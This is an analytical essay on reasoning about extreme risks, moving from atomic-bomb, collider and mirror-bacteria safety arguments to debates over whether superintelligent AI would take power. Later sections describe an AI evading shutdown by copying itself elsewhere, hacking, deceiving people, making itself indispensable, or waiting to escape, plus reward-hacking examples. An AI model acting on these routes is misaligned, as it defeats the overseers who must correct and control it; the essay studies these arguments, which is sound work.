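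Mechanistic evidence can also be unreliable. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* reports the philosopher Miriam Solomon's point that countless treatments make scientific sense, and even work in animals, but fail in people. Estrogen lowers the concentration of fats in the blood, so researchers predicted that it would reduce deaths from heart disease, but it didn't. In medicine a trial can reveal such a mistake, but nobody can run a trial of a disaster that would kill everyone. If the thesis applied strictly to such disasters, nobody could ever establish what would cause them. People still have to judge how probable such disasters are, using what they know about the mechanism and about related events.

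### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would destroy the world. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that his calculations suggested the heat might start runaway nuclear fusion in the atmosphere, and that he took them to Hans Bethe and other Manhattan Project colleagues. His conditional warning included a definite mechanism. The explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air collide fast enough to fuse, and the energy released would heat the next layer of air.

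The fire can spread only if each layer gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Three of the project's scientists wrote up the calculation in 1946, in Los Alamos report LA-602. Hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes through the transparent air. The scientists didn't know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a rate that was probably far too high. Even at that rate, the losses always "overcompensate the gains", according to the summary in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin narrowed at very high temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce them. The scientists still wanted more work on the subject because the argument was complex and the experiments behind it were inadequate.

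Because Teller had named a particular reaction, his colleagues could calculate whether it would keep going. They could not have done this for a vague fear that a huge explosion might somehow end the world. Such calculations can also show what a real danger would require. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that a bomb could ignite the oceans if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb had a yield of twenty million megatons.

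### Black holes in a collider

When the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was about to collide protons at higher energies than any earlier machine, some people feared that it would make a black hole that would consume the Earth. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examined this fear. Microscopic black holes are possible at these energies only if space has extra dimensions of a suitable kind, and physicists expect them to evaporate almost instantly. But there were suggestions that they might not always evaporate, and some people asked what a stable one would do.

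Giddings and Mangano saw a gap in the usual reassurance about the collider, which was that the Earth has survived being hit by cosmic rays with more energy than the collider can produce. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast, and if it had no electric charge it might pass straight through the planet, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay inside it.

They closed the gap by assuming, against their own expectations, that stable and uncharged black holes exist. How fast one would grow depends on the distance beyond which extra dimensions no longer affect gravity. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometers, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to grow dangerous. If it is more, the black hole might threaten the Earth sooner. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast black holes,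 and astronomers know of some that are at least a billion years old. Their survival rules out dangerous black holes whenever the distance is more than about 1.5 nanometers. The two ranges overlap, so together the arguments cover every case.

Wherever Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they chose the assumption least favorable to safety, which meant the fastest black hole growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Cosmic rays had also been hitting stars for a very long time, which provided evidence close to that from a trial.

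### How far can anyone trust a tiny probability?

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put it at less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. People need a probability that also allows for a mistake in the argument, and the law of total probability shows how much that possibility can change the result.

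Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and that even if it is, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then the overall probability is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

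Mistakes of this size are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Even careful physicists have left things out. Before the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they did not account for the contribution of one form of lithium. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

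An earlier safety argument for another collider, the RHIC at Brookhaven, also had a flaw. It relied on the Earth having survived cosmic-ray collisions. But even if such disasters were common, anyone able to consider the question would be living on a planet that had escaped them. Two researchers pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still very low, at less than one in a trillion per year.

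The least certain number in the calculation is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues estimated how low it would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. They thought nobody should assume so low a figure without a substantive argument.

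Part of such an argument is available. Even if physicists were mistaken about neutron stars, black holes would be dangerous only if space had the right extra dimensions and the collider made black holes that failed to evaporate and somehow lost their charge. Ord and colleagues accept that several lines of defense make the case for safety much stronger, since a later one still protects people if an earlier one fails. Their estimate of the remaining danger may be too high, but they are right that nobody can justify 10⁻⁴⁰ by physics alone.

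Even on Ord and colleagues' view, a mechanism matters because it gives people a reason to worry about one action more than its opposite. A sceptic might object that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible mechanism by which dropping the pencil would do so, and therefore *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal.

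### A warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their DNA from one form and their proteins from the other. "Mirror" bacteria would have all of these molecules reversed. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, say that no such organism exists yet but that scientists might develop one in the next 10 to 30 years.

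The central worry about mirror life is much older than the present alarm. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025) cites a 1992 letter in *Science* warning that normal organisms would be unable to attack mirror life, and a 2010 *Wired* article that made a similar point. These warnings explained the mechanism in a sentence or so, but evidently did not stop the work. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the European Union, the United States and China have all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

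A detailed analysis by 38 scientists, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), had much more effect. It explained how the harm could happen. Immune systems depend on the shapes of molecules to recognize and fight bacteria, so they might respond poorly to mirror bacteria. Many of the predators and viruses that control ordinary bacteria might also be ineffective against them. Mirror bacteria that escaped could then infect many kinds of plants and animals, including people, and spread too widely for anyone to remove. Most of the scientists had at first doubted that the risk was serious, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, but they recommended that nobody do so unless compelling evidence of safety emerged.

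Experiments support some steps of this argument. Mirror-image proteins, for instance, do not reliably cause the immune system to produce antibodies. Robin Hanson wanted this sort of evidence from nearby cases from people who warn about AI. But nobody has observed a whole mirror organism, and experts still disagree about what one would do. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a September 2025 workshop where one speaker said that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat was lacking, and several asked whether mirror organisms could survive in nature.

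Governments and scientists have begun to discuss precautions anyway. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) calls for American policymakers to start now on measures that take a long time, such as laws and treaties. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) covers a meeting where one of the Geneva organization's advisers argued for a few narrow red lines rather than sweeping global rules. In July 2026 Ireland reported that no research group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism.

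The mechanism is far less certain for mirror bacteria than in the collider case, but forgoing them means giving up much less than stopping a major technology would. Adamala and colleagues see little benefit in mirror bacteria, because scientists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. Companies expect enormous benefits from more capable AI, so an equally uncertain argument would be less likely to persuade them to stop.

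### Where AI differs

People who warn about AI usually claim a much larger risk than anyone claimed for the collider. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that their probabilities are "very far from tiny" and compares them with the judgment of the engineers who warned about the *Challenger* space shuttle before it broke apart in 1986. Those engineers also lacked large statistical trials and had to rely partly on expert judgment.

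With numbers like these, the correction for a flawed argument can go either way. Suppose someone has an argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case they would put the danger at 10%. Their overall figure should be about 81%:

(0.99 × 0.8) + (0.10 × 0.2) = 0.812

A sceptic whose argument puts the danger at one in a million, and who has the same doubts about that argument, should estimate the danger at about 2%. Arguments about future AI probably deserve more doubt than calculations about black holes, so both extreme confidence and extreme reassurance are hard to defend.

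This doubt arises partly because no settled theory predicts what an advanced AI system would do. The scientists who studied the bomb could use well-tested physics to calculate how fast hot air loses energy. Where they were ignorant, they could assume the worst and still find that the fire would go out. Assuming the worst about a superintelligence doesn't help in the same way, because anyone who assumes that the system has harmful aims and can do anything physics allows has already assumed the disaster. Assuming that it has no harmful aims rules out most of the disaster in advance. People disagree about which assumptions are right, and nobody can yet calculate the answer from how developers train a system.

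The other difference is that an AI system might choose among different means. A capable system that pursued a goal could notice that people had blocked one route and deliberately try another. Nitrogen nuclei and bacteria can't plan, though bacteria can evolve, and Adamala and colleagues warn that evolution might undo safeguards that scientists build into a mirror organism. Scientists came close to showing that the bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere when they showed that one reaction would die out. To show that a capable, goal-pursuing AI system is safe, they would have to rule out routes that nobody has listed, or show that the system would have no reason to look for them.

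## Can an outcome be foreseen when the path cannot?

A planner's ability to switch routes makes it hard to stop, but can also make the result easier to predict. In a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city unfamiliar to Yudkowsky. He can't tell which way the friend will turn at the next junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of the city and had to make different turns.

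People usually predict physical events by working forwards from the present. But a passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport can predict that he will get there without even knowing where the journey starts. He needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city. If a road is closed, the friend will take another.

Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature at midnight without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many guests are in the house. But if the boiler is too weak for a very cold night, the house will get cold however well the thermostat works.

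*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in mathematics and AI, applies the same reasoning to planners smarter than the person predicting them. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write about a human with artificially enhanced intelligence until his editor told him that nobody could write that story. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't predict every move, but they knew it would try to win.

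Arbital uses an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue, to show what this knowledge adds. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a weak player, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but the player should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue. When a move surprises someone who knows a little more about chess, it is probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, but probably a strong move that the player overlooked if Deep Blue did.

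Arbital adds that this can fail in very simple, closed settings. A careful child can learn perfect play at tic-tac-toe and so always draw, even against a superintelligence.

### Easy calls and hard calls

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use this idea to argue that superintelligence would lead to disaster, without specifying a route. Adler's review explains that they don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, what technique will produce it or what steps it would take to defeat people. They call such predictions "hard calls", because small changes in the world could change the answers. "Easy calls" are about where things end up. For example, an ice cube in a cup of water will melt, although nobody can predict the path of each molecule. The chess program Stockfish will beat almost anyone, even though its opponents can't predict its moves.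 Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about a fictional AI called Sable, but their argument doesn't depend on events following that story.

The ice cube and the chess program are predictable for different reasons. The ice melts without anything steering its molecules, because nearly every way they could move leads to that result. A similar argument about AI would be that nearly all the goals a system might acquire would be bad for people, which is a claim about motive. Stockfish, by contrast, wins because it selects moves that lead to a win, even though most possible sequences of moves don't. The chess example is about means, so it is the better model for the claim that a superintelligence would defeat people who tried to stop it.

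The page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its aims.

### Why the chess prediction works

Chess players can put a number on this kind of confidence. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

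expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players have an expected score of 0.5. For a gap of 800 points, such as between a grandmaster rated 2,600 and a good club player rated 1,800,

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−2)) = 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99.

Over a hundred games, that could mean 98 wins and two draws. Someone who has never seen a chessboard can make this prediction, because the formula requires no knowledge of openings or tactics.

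The ratings stay accurate because players' results keep correcting them. After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a fixed number. If K is 20, a player with an expected score of 0.99 gains 0.2 points by winning and loses 19.8 by losing. An inflated rating will therefore soon fall. The two players don't need to have met before, since a chain of games against other players connects them.

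The prediction relies on a known goal, fixed rules, equal starting material and a measured record of skill. Each of these is less certain in a contest between AI and humanity.

The formula assumes that both players want to win. A grandmaster who wants to lose to his daughter can do so just as reliably, so we can't predict the result from his rating without knowing what he wants. For an AI system, we need an argument about motive to establish its goal. The rest of the comparison is about what would happen if a system did try to take power from people.

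Chess players are limited to legal moves, but no such rules would bind people or an AI system. People could cut off its electricity, and it could exploit a weakness in their software that nobody had noticed. This freedom might favor the more inventive side. But chess moves have fixed consequences that a player can work out by thinking, whereas people often have to learn about the real world through slow experiments.

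The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress this difference in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours, by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because they had to learn on real roads where mistakes could kill people. In a reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The group explains that AI systems have needed far more data than people to learn the same thing, and sees no reason why future systems should. That is a good reason to doubt that AI must take decades to learn about the world, but it doesn't show that a system could learn everything it needed without experiments that people might notice.

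There is also no record of contests between a superintelligence and humanity. Supporters of the argument partly make up for this by including the gap in intelligence in the antecedent, since the book defines superintelligence as "smarter than any living human, smarter than humanity collectively". As with an antecedent that includes goals, this may lower P(A), because a system could be better than any individual at nearly every mental task and still be less capable than eight billion people working together. Chess ratings measure how much a gap in skill affects the result of a game, but a definition can't establish how much a given gap in intelligence would matter in a struggle for power.

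### What if the stronger player starts with less?

Humanity would begin the contest with almost everything, including the power stations, factories, armies and the computers on which the AI runs. A strong chess player creates a similar imbalance by giving a weaker one "odds", which means starting without some of the usual pieces. In 2016 the chess program Komodo played four games against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, giving him a different head start in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Komodo won one game and drew three.

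A rough way to include a head start in the formula is to subtract its value in rating points, H, from the gap:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−(D − H)/400)).

If D is 800 and the head start is worth 600 points, the stronger player still has an expected score of 0.76. If it is worth 1,000 points, the expected score drops to 0.24. Real chess isn't quite this simple, because the same piece can be worth more between masters than between beginners, who often give pieces away by accident. Players could still estimate H by playing many games at odds, but nobody can do this for humanity's head start over a superintelligence.

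Skill can't overcome every head start. The best chess program can't win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. A superintelligence on a single computer with no connection to anything and nobody reading its output would be in much the same position. But companies build AI systems to use them, and a useful system has to affect the world somehow.

A chess player can't buy extra pieces or recruit the opponent's, but an AI system might gain resources before any open conflict. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an economic analysis of an AI that seizes resources to make paperclips, assumes the AI must use resources to develop the ability to take things, whether by clever trading or violence. In the model, the AI can take everything from anyone less powerful, so it must first take from the weak to get the resources it needs to take from the strong. That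 would give people time to respond if they noticed, but they might not notice or object if the AI earned its resources by doing useful work. It could also use those resources to run more copies of itself, which is how the AIs in Cold Takes' account come to outnumber people.

So neither side can settle the matter by pointing to a single advantage. People who have nearly all the resources could still lose them, and a very intelligent system could start with too few. An argument that AI would cause disaster doesn't have to list its moves, but it should include some reason to think the system would start with enough access to people, money or computers for its intelligence to matter.

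### Limits that no intelligence removes

Some things are impossible to predict even for a perfect reasoner. The research group AI Impacts works through an example in AI Impacts' *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, and the player tries to keep it there for as long as possible. Let R be the radius of each disk and L the shortest distance between two of them. If the player's aim is off by a tiny distance db, the ball hits the curved surface at a slightly different angle. The difference is at least db/R, and the bounce doubles it. By the time the ball has traveled a distance L to the next disk, the error has grown to at least

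(2L/R) × db.

With disks of radius 2 cm that are 5 cm apart, the error grows at least fivefold at each bounce. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ meters, becomes

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm

after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from usefully aiming more precisely than this, so no intelligence can predict the ball's path any further ahead.

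Better measurement helps surprisingly little. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimeter can predict the ball's path for only three or four bounces. Aiming a million times more precisely would add only eight or nine bounces.

Systems that magnify small errors are called chaotic. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the weather as the classic example. Detailed forecasts for more than about ten days ahead are worse than guesses based on the usual weather for that place and time of year. They report that neurons can also behave chaotically, and think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. In some stories, an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, which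 starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that an AI could not count on such a plan.

But a good planner can avoid relying on such plans. AI Impacts notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and then aim for ramps that score well and return the ball to them. They stay away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. AI Impacts treats this as a sign that chaos limits skill, but a commenter on a forum copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replies that control usually works this way. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that people can sometimes make a chaotic system predictable by interfering with it. For example, a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, swings chaotically but will stay upright if its support vibrates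 fast enough.

The same essay objects that the argument from chaos proves too much, since people carry out ambitious plans in the same unpredictable world. Chaos would protect people from a superintelligence only if they had already found nearly all the predictable patterns worth exploiting, and continued scientific progress suggests that they haven't.

Chaos is a good objection to a story that depends on a long chain of exact predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that, since they call such details hard calls. Chaos is a problem for their easy call only if the final outcome also depends on small accidents. An AI that tried to escape early might fail because a technician happened to check the right log. With enough time and access, an AI that waited might prepare until no single accident could ruin its plan.

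### Capability and power

Stockfish is far better at chess than any human but has no power over anyone. It beats people only because they choose to play it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who warn about superintelligence overlook this distinction between capability and power. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and argue that it, rather than intelligence, determines what AI will do to society. Kalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's diagram of two views about how AI could get out of control. On the view they reject, a system that becomes more capable more or less automatically becomes more powerful. On their own view, whether this happens depends on institutions and rules, which determine who uses the system and what they let it do.

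Their later guide to AI as Normal Technology says that many of the limits on AI's power are outside the AI systems. A system can't remove these limits just by improving its own design. For example, a bank might require two employees to approve every large transfer. Being more intelligent wouldn't give a program the right to approve one. It would have to trick the employees, break into the bank's computers or convince the bank to change its rules.

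Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think a sufficiently capable system could do these things, or that people would hand over the power. AI Futures Project expects the most aggressive users to determine how quickly AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that much of doctors' use of AI is mundane, such as transcribing notes, and that only about 12% of doctors in a 2024 survey asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Asking for advice is also very different from letting a system treat patients on its own. Still, AI Futures Project has shown one way capability can lead to power. People tend to rely on things that work, and they gain more from relying on a more capable system.

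The two sides also disagree about how far AI can outperform people at skills that would help it gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human teams with simple tools already perform nearly as well as possible. They see chess as different because huge amounts of calculation give a computer a decisive advantage.

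Suppose, for example, that chance events make it impossible to predict more than 80% of close elections correctly, and that expert teams already predict 75%. Then no forecaster, however intelligent, could beat those teams by more than five percentage points.

AI Futures Project agrees that ceilings exist but sees no reason to put them at the human level. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found people who forecast much better than the professional pundits who might have seemed the best possible in 1980, and new ways of combining forecasts did better still. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant a fixed biological limit, because people get better as their tools, including AI, improve. This makes it harder to refute their prediction by pointing to past progress. But AI tools would help people in a conflict with AI only if those people could trust the tools.

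The argument also doesn't need AI to be better than people at everything. A system no better at persuasion might still be much better at finding flaws in software, and could rely on that instead. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without making it share human values, by means such as auditing and monitoring. These measures would have to work against such a system while it looked for ways around them. AI Futures Project compares this to relying on a good password for protection from Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Precautions that stop ordinary criminals may not stop an opponent with far more skill and determination.

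Adler describes a milder version of the same disagreement. The journalist Timothy B. Lee agrees with him that an AI system will probably escape from a laboratory one day, spread across the internet and do significant damage. But Lee doubts that it could cause human extinction, partly because he doubts that great intelligence makes that much difference. The chess analogy can't persuade him, because it assumes a contest decided almost entirely by skill.

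### Chances to intervene

Another reply to the easy call is that people would have several opportunities to stop the disaster. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and set it out as follows:

- A dangerous superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
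- At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
- Therefore, people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

The checkpoints include building the system at all, giving up control over the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave this advice about a doomsday computer: "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity for as long as it depended on people for electricity and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was trying to wipe them out, and then turn off the computers. He has since become more worried about AI, though mainly about people misusing it.

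Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence would offer little protection. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, deceive people with fake videos and hack into military networks. It would expect people to try to switch it off, so it could copy itself elsewhere beforehand or make itself so important to power grids and banks that a shutdown would cause chaos.

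This reply is another version of the Stockfish argument. Swoboda and colleagues infer from the definition of superintelligence, which covers planning and persuasion, that it would get past any obstacles people put in its way. This should convince someone who already accepts that enough intelligence brings power, but it gives Narayanan and Kapoor little reason to change their minds because they question that step. The examples help because each names a specific way around a checkpoint, and security experts could study how well it would work.

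Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the decision whether to build superintelligence at all, but they see two difficulties. People would have to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous, which is hard because new abilities have sometimes surprised developers and nobody fully understands how the systems work. Everyone who could build it would also have to hold back. When an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, no leading laboratory joined.

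Pinker's advice is compatible with the book's title. Refusing to build superintelligence reduces P(A), while a working off switch would reduce P(C|A). A critic who wants to show that superintelligence would not be dangerous once it existed needs the off switch, or another protection that would work even against a system trying to defeat it.

### A driver with an unknown destination

Adler divides the book's case into three claims: that superintelligence would have goals its makers didn't intend, that it could best achieve those goals without thriving humans around, and that it would be capable enough to get its way. The chess analogy supports only the claim about capability. If a superintelligence far more capable than all of humanity were trying to take control, and had enough access to the world to use its abilities, people would have good reason to expect it to succeed even if nobody could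 say how. A critic who insisted on the exact route would be asking for more than the prediction needs. For a system only slightly better than the best humans, or one with very limited access, the head start matters much more, so it is reasonable to ask for a plausible route.

None of this shows that the system would have a reason to act against people. A passenger can be confident that a skilled driver will get wherever the driver is going without knowing where that is. What an AI would want has to be argued separately, and it matters more the more capable the system is.

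## Which steps in the AI argument need a mechanism?

An argument about AI danger can assume what the AI would want by stating it in the antecedent. "If someone builds a superintelligence that wants people gone, people will be gone" is nearly certain, because it assumes the motive and most of the means. Hardly anyone would ask for a mechanism, but many people would doubt that anyone will ever build such a thing. The antecedent of "If someone builds a very capable AI, people will be gone" is more plausible, since many companies are trying to build one, but it is far from obvious why disaster would follow.

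Let W mean that someone builds a very capable AI, and S mean that someone builds a very capable AI that wants people gone. With C as the disaster,

P(C|W) = P(C|S)P(S|W) + P(C|W and not S)P(not S|W).

Suppose a worried person is 90% sure of W and 95% sure that S would lead to disaster. Multiplying the two gives 86%, but this is a mistake, because the 95% belongs to S and not to W. The calculation also needs P(S|W), the chance that a very capable AI would turn out to want people gone. If that is 5%, and we ignore disasters that don't involve a hostile AI, the total is

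0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.04,

or 4%. If it is 60%, the total is 51%. P(S|W) depends on how developers make AI systems and what the systems become as a result, so nobody can get it from a definition. It takes a causal story, or observations of systems similar enough to the ones in question.

Few people would make this mistake if the two antecedents were written side by side, but it is much easier to make when the same word is used for both.

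### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the standard argument of doing this with the word "intelligence". They reconstruct the argument as follows:

- Superintelligent AI may well arrive, and people would be unable to control it.
- An agent with any level of intelligence can have any goals (the "orthogonality thesis").
- Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

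They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking which battles are worth fighting.

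A chess program that considers only the board is not dangerous. To become dangerous, it would have to take in facts beyond the board, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can notice this would never notice that its goal is a poor one. Their example is a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. Defenders of the argument expect it to work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but apparently don't expect it to realize that "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

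In the main reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent system could consider whether its goal is a good one, but it would need some standard to judge by. For example, a system that wants only to make paperclips might wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. While it is deciding, it still wants paperclips, so it judges each option by how many paperclips would result, and keeping its present goal nearly always comes out ahead. It might switch if a more powerful AI promised to maintain a mountain of paperclips in return, but only for the sake of the paperclips.

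This is a mechanism, and it explains why a system could think about ethics at length without changing its behavior. Häggström admits that it would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any agent who knows them will act on them. He also admits that his reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. He doubts the three claims but gives them some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it.

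Häggström has the stronger argument here, because a system doesn't need to be stupid or unreflective to keep a bad goal. But while his mechanism explains how a system would keep a goal, neither it nor the orthogonality thesis explains how the system would get one. The thesis is only that a very intelligent system *can* have almost any goal. This is a good answer to someone who thinks great intelligence guarantees kindness, but it doesn't make a harmful goal likely. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that people defend the bare possibility and then overstate the chance of hostile AI. This is the same mistake as using the 95% for S with the antecedent W. Häggström puts the risk from AI over the next century at roughly 10%, but he bases that on a book-length case, not on the orthogonality thesis alone.

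### When does a system have a goal?

The term "goal-directed" can mislead people in the same way. Several of the objections in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, concern a missing causal link. Grace points out that companies have good reasons to build systems that pursue goals, since customers can then name a result and leave the system to work out the steps. But the dangerous kind of system judges every possible action by how much it serves the goal and always takes the best one. Such a system has a reason to control anything that might be useful, which could be almost everything.

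A system can be useful without being willing to do anything for its goal. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as moving north if it is in the hallway. It reliably tidies the house, but it never looks for new ways to get houses tidied. Or a system might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who plans carefully and studies competitors but never considers manipulating everyone's brains. Customers might prefer such systems, because one that would do anything for its goal is hard to use safely.

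Defenders of the argument often say that training or self-improvement would push systems towards the dangerous kind, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes effort and so has a reason to correct them. Grace accepts that this push may exist but asks how strong it is, and how far a system would have to move before it became dangerous. She also doubts that every correction would help. Suppose a system likes apples more than bananas, bananas as much as oranges, oranges more than pears, and pears more than apples. If it notices the trouble with oranges and pears and decides to like them equally, its preferences are still circular.

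The goal also has to extend far enough into the future. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to save for a better coach. Taking over the world would take a long time, and Grace sees no clear reason why training a system on short tasks would make it care about distant results, though it might.

In August 2022, Grace could describe a future in which most customers wanted systems like GPT or DALL-E that turn an input into an output. Since then, companies have built agents that work by themselves on tasks that would take a person many hours. The commercial incentive to build systems with goals and longer plans has turned out to be strong. But an agent that works on a customer's software all day may have no goals about what happens after it finishes, so whether AI systems will have distant goals is still an open question.

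### From useful to catastrophic

Even a system with long-term goals might not seek power over people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which he posted in June, examines this part of the argument more closely than anyone else. David Thorstad is a philosopher, and he starts with a statement of instrumental convergence that another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, published in 2012. Bostrom wrote that some things would help an agent achieve its goals in a wide range of cases, "implying" that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad separates this into two claims and adds one that the argument about disaster also needs:

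- **Goal Realization:** Some things would make agents more likely to achieve their goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So Goal Realization can be true of money without Goal Pursuit being true of robbery. Even most bank robbers don't want to rule the world. Each stronger claim requires some reason to think the agent lacks other values that would stop it.

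The usual reason is misalignment. Thorstad replies that the word covers too much, since a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is also misaligned. The argument needs a system that cares far too little about people losing power, or cares so much about something else that it outweighs this concern. He discusses familiar examples of training gone wrong. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, which was supposed to open chests with keys, came to value the keys for their own sake and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue, but says that none is nearly as large as the argument requires and that many involve very simple systems.

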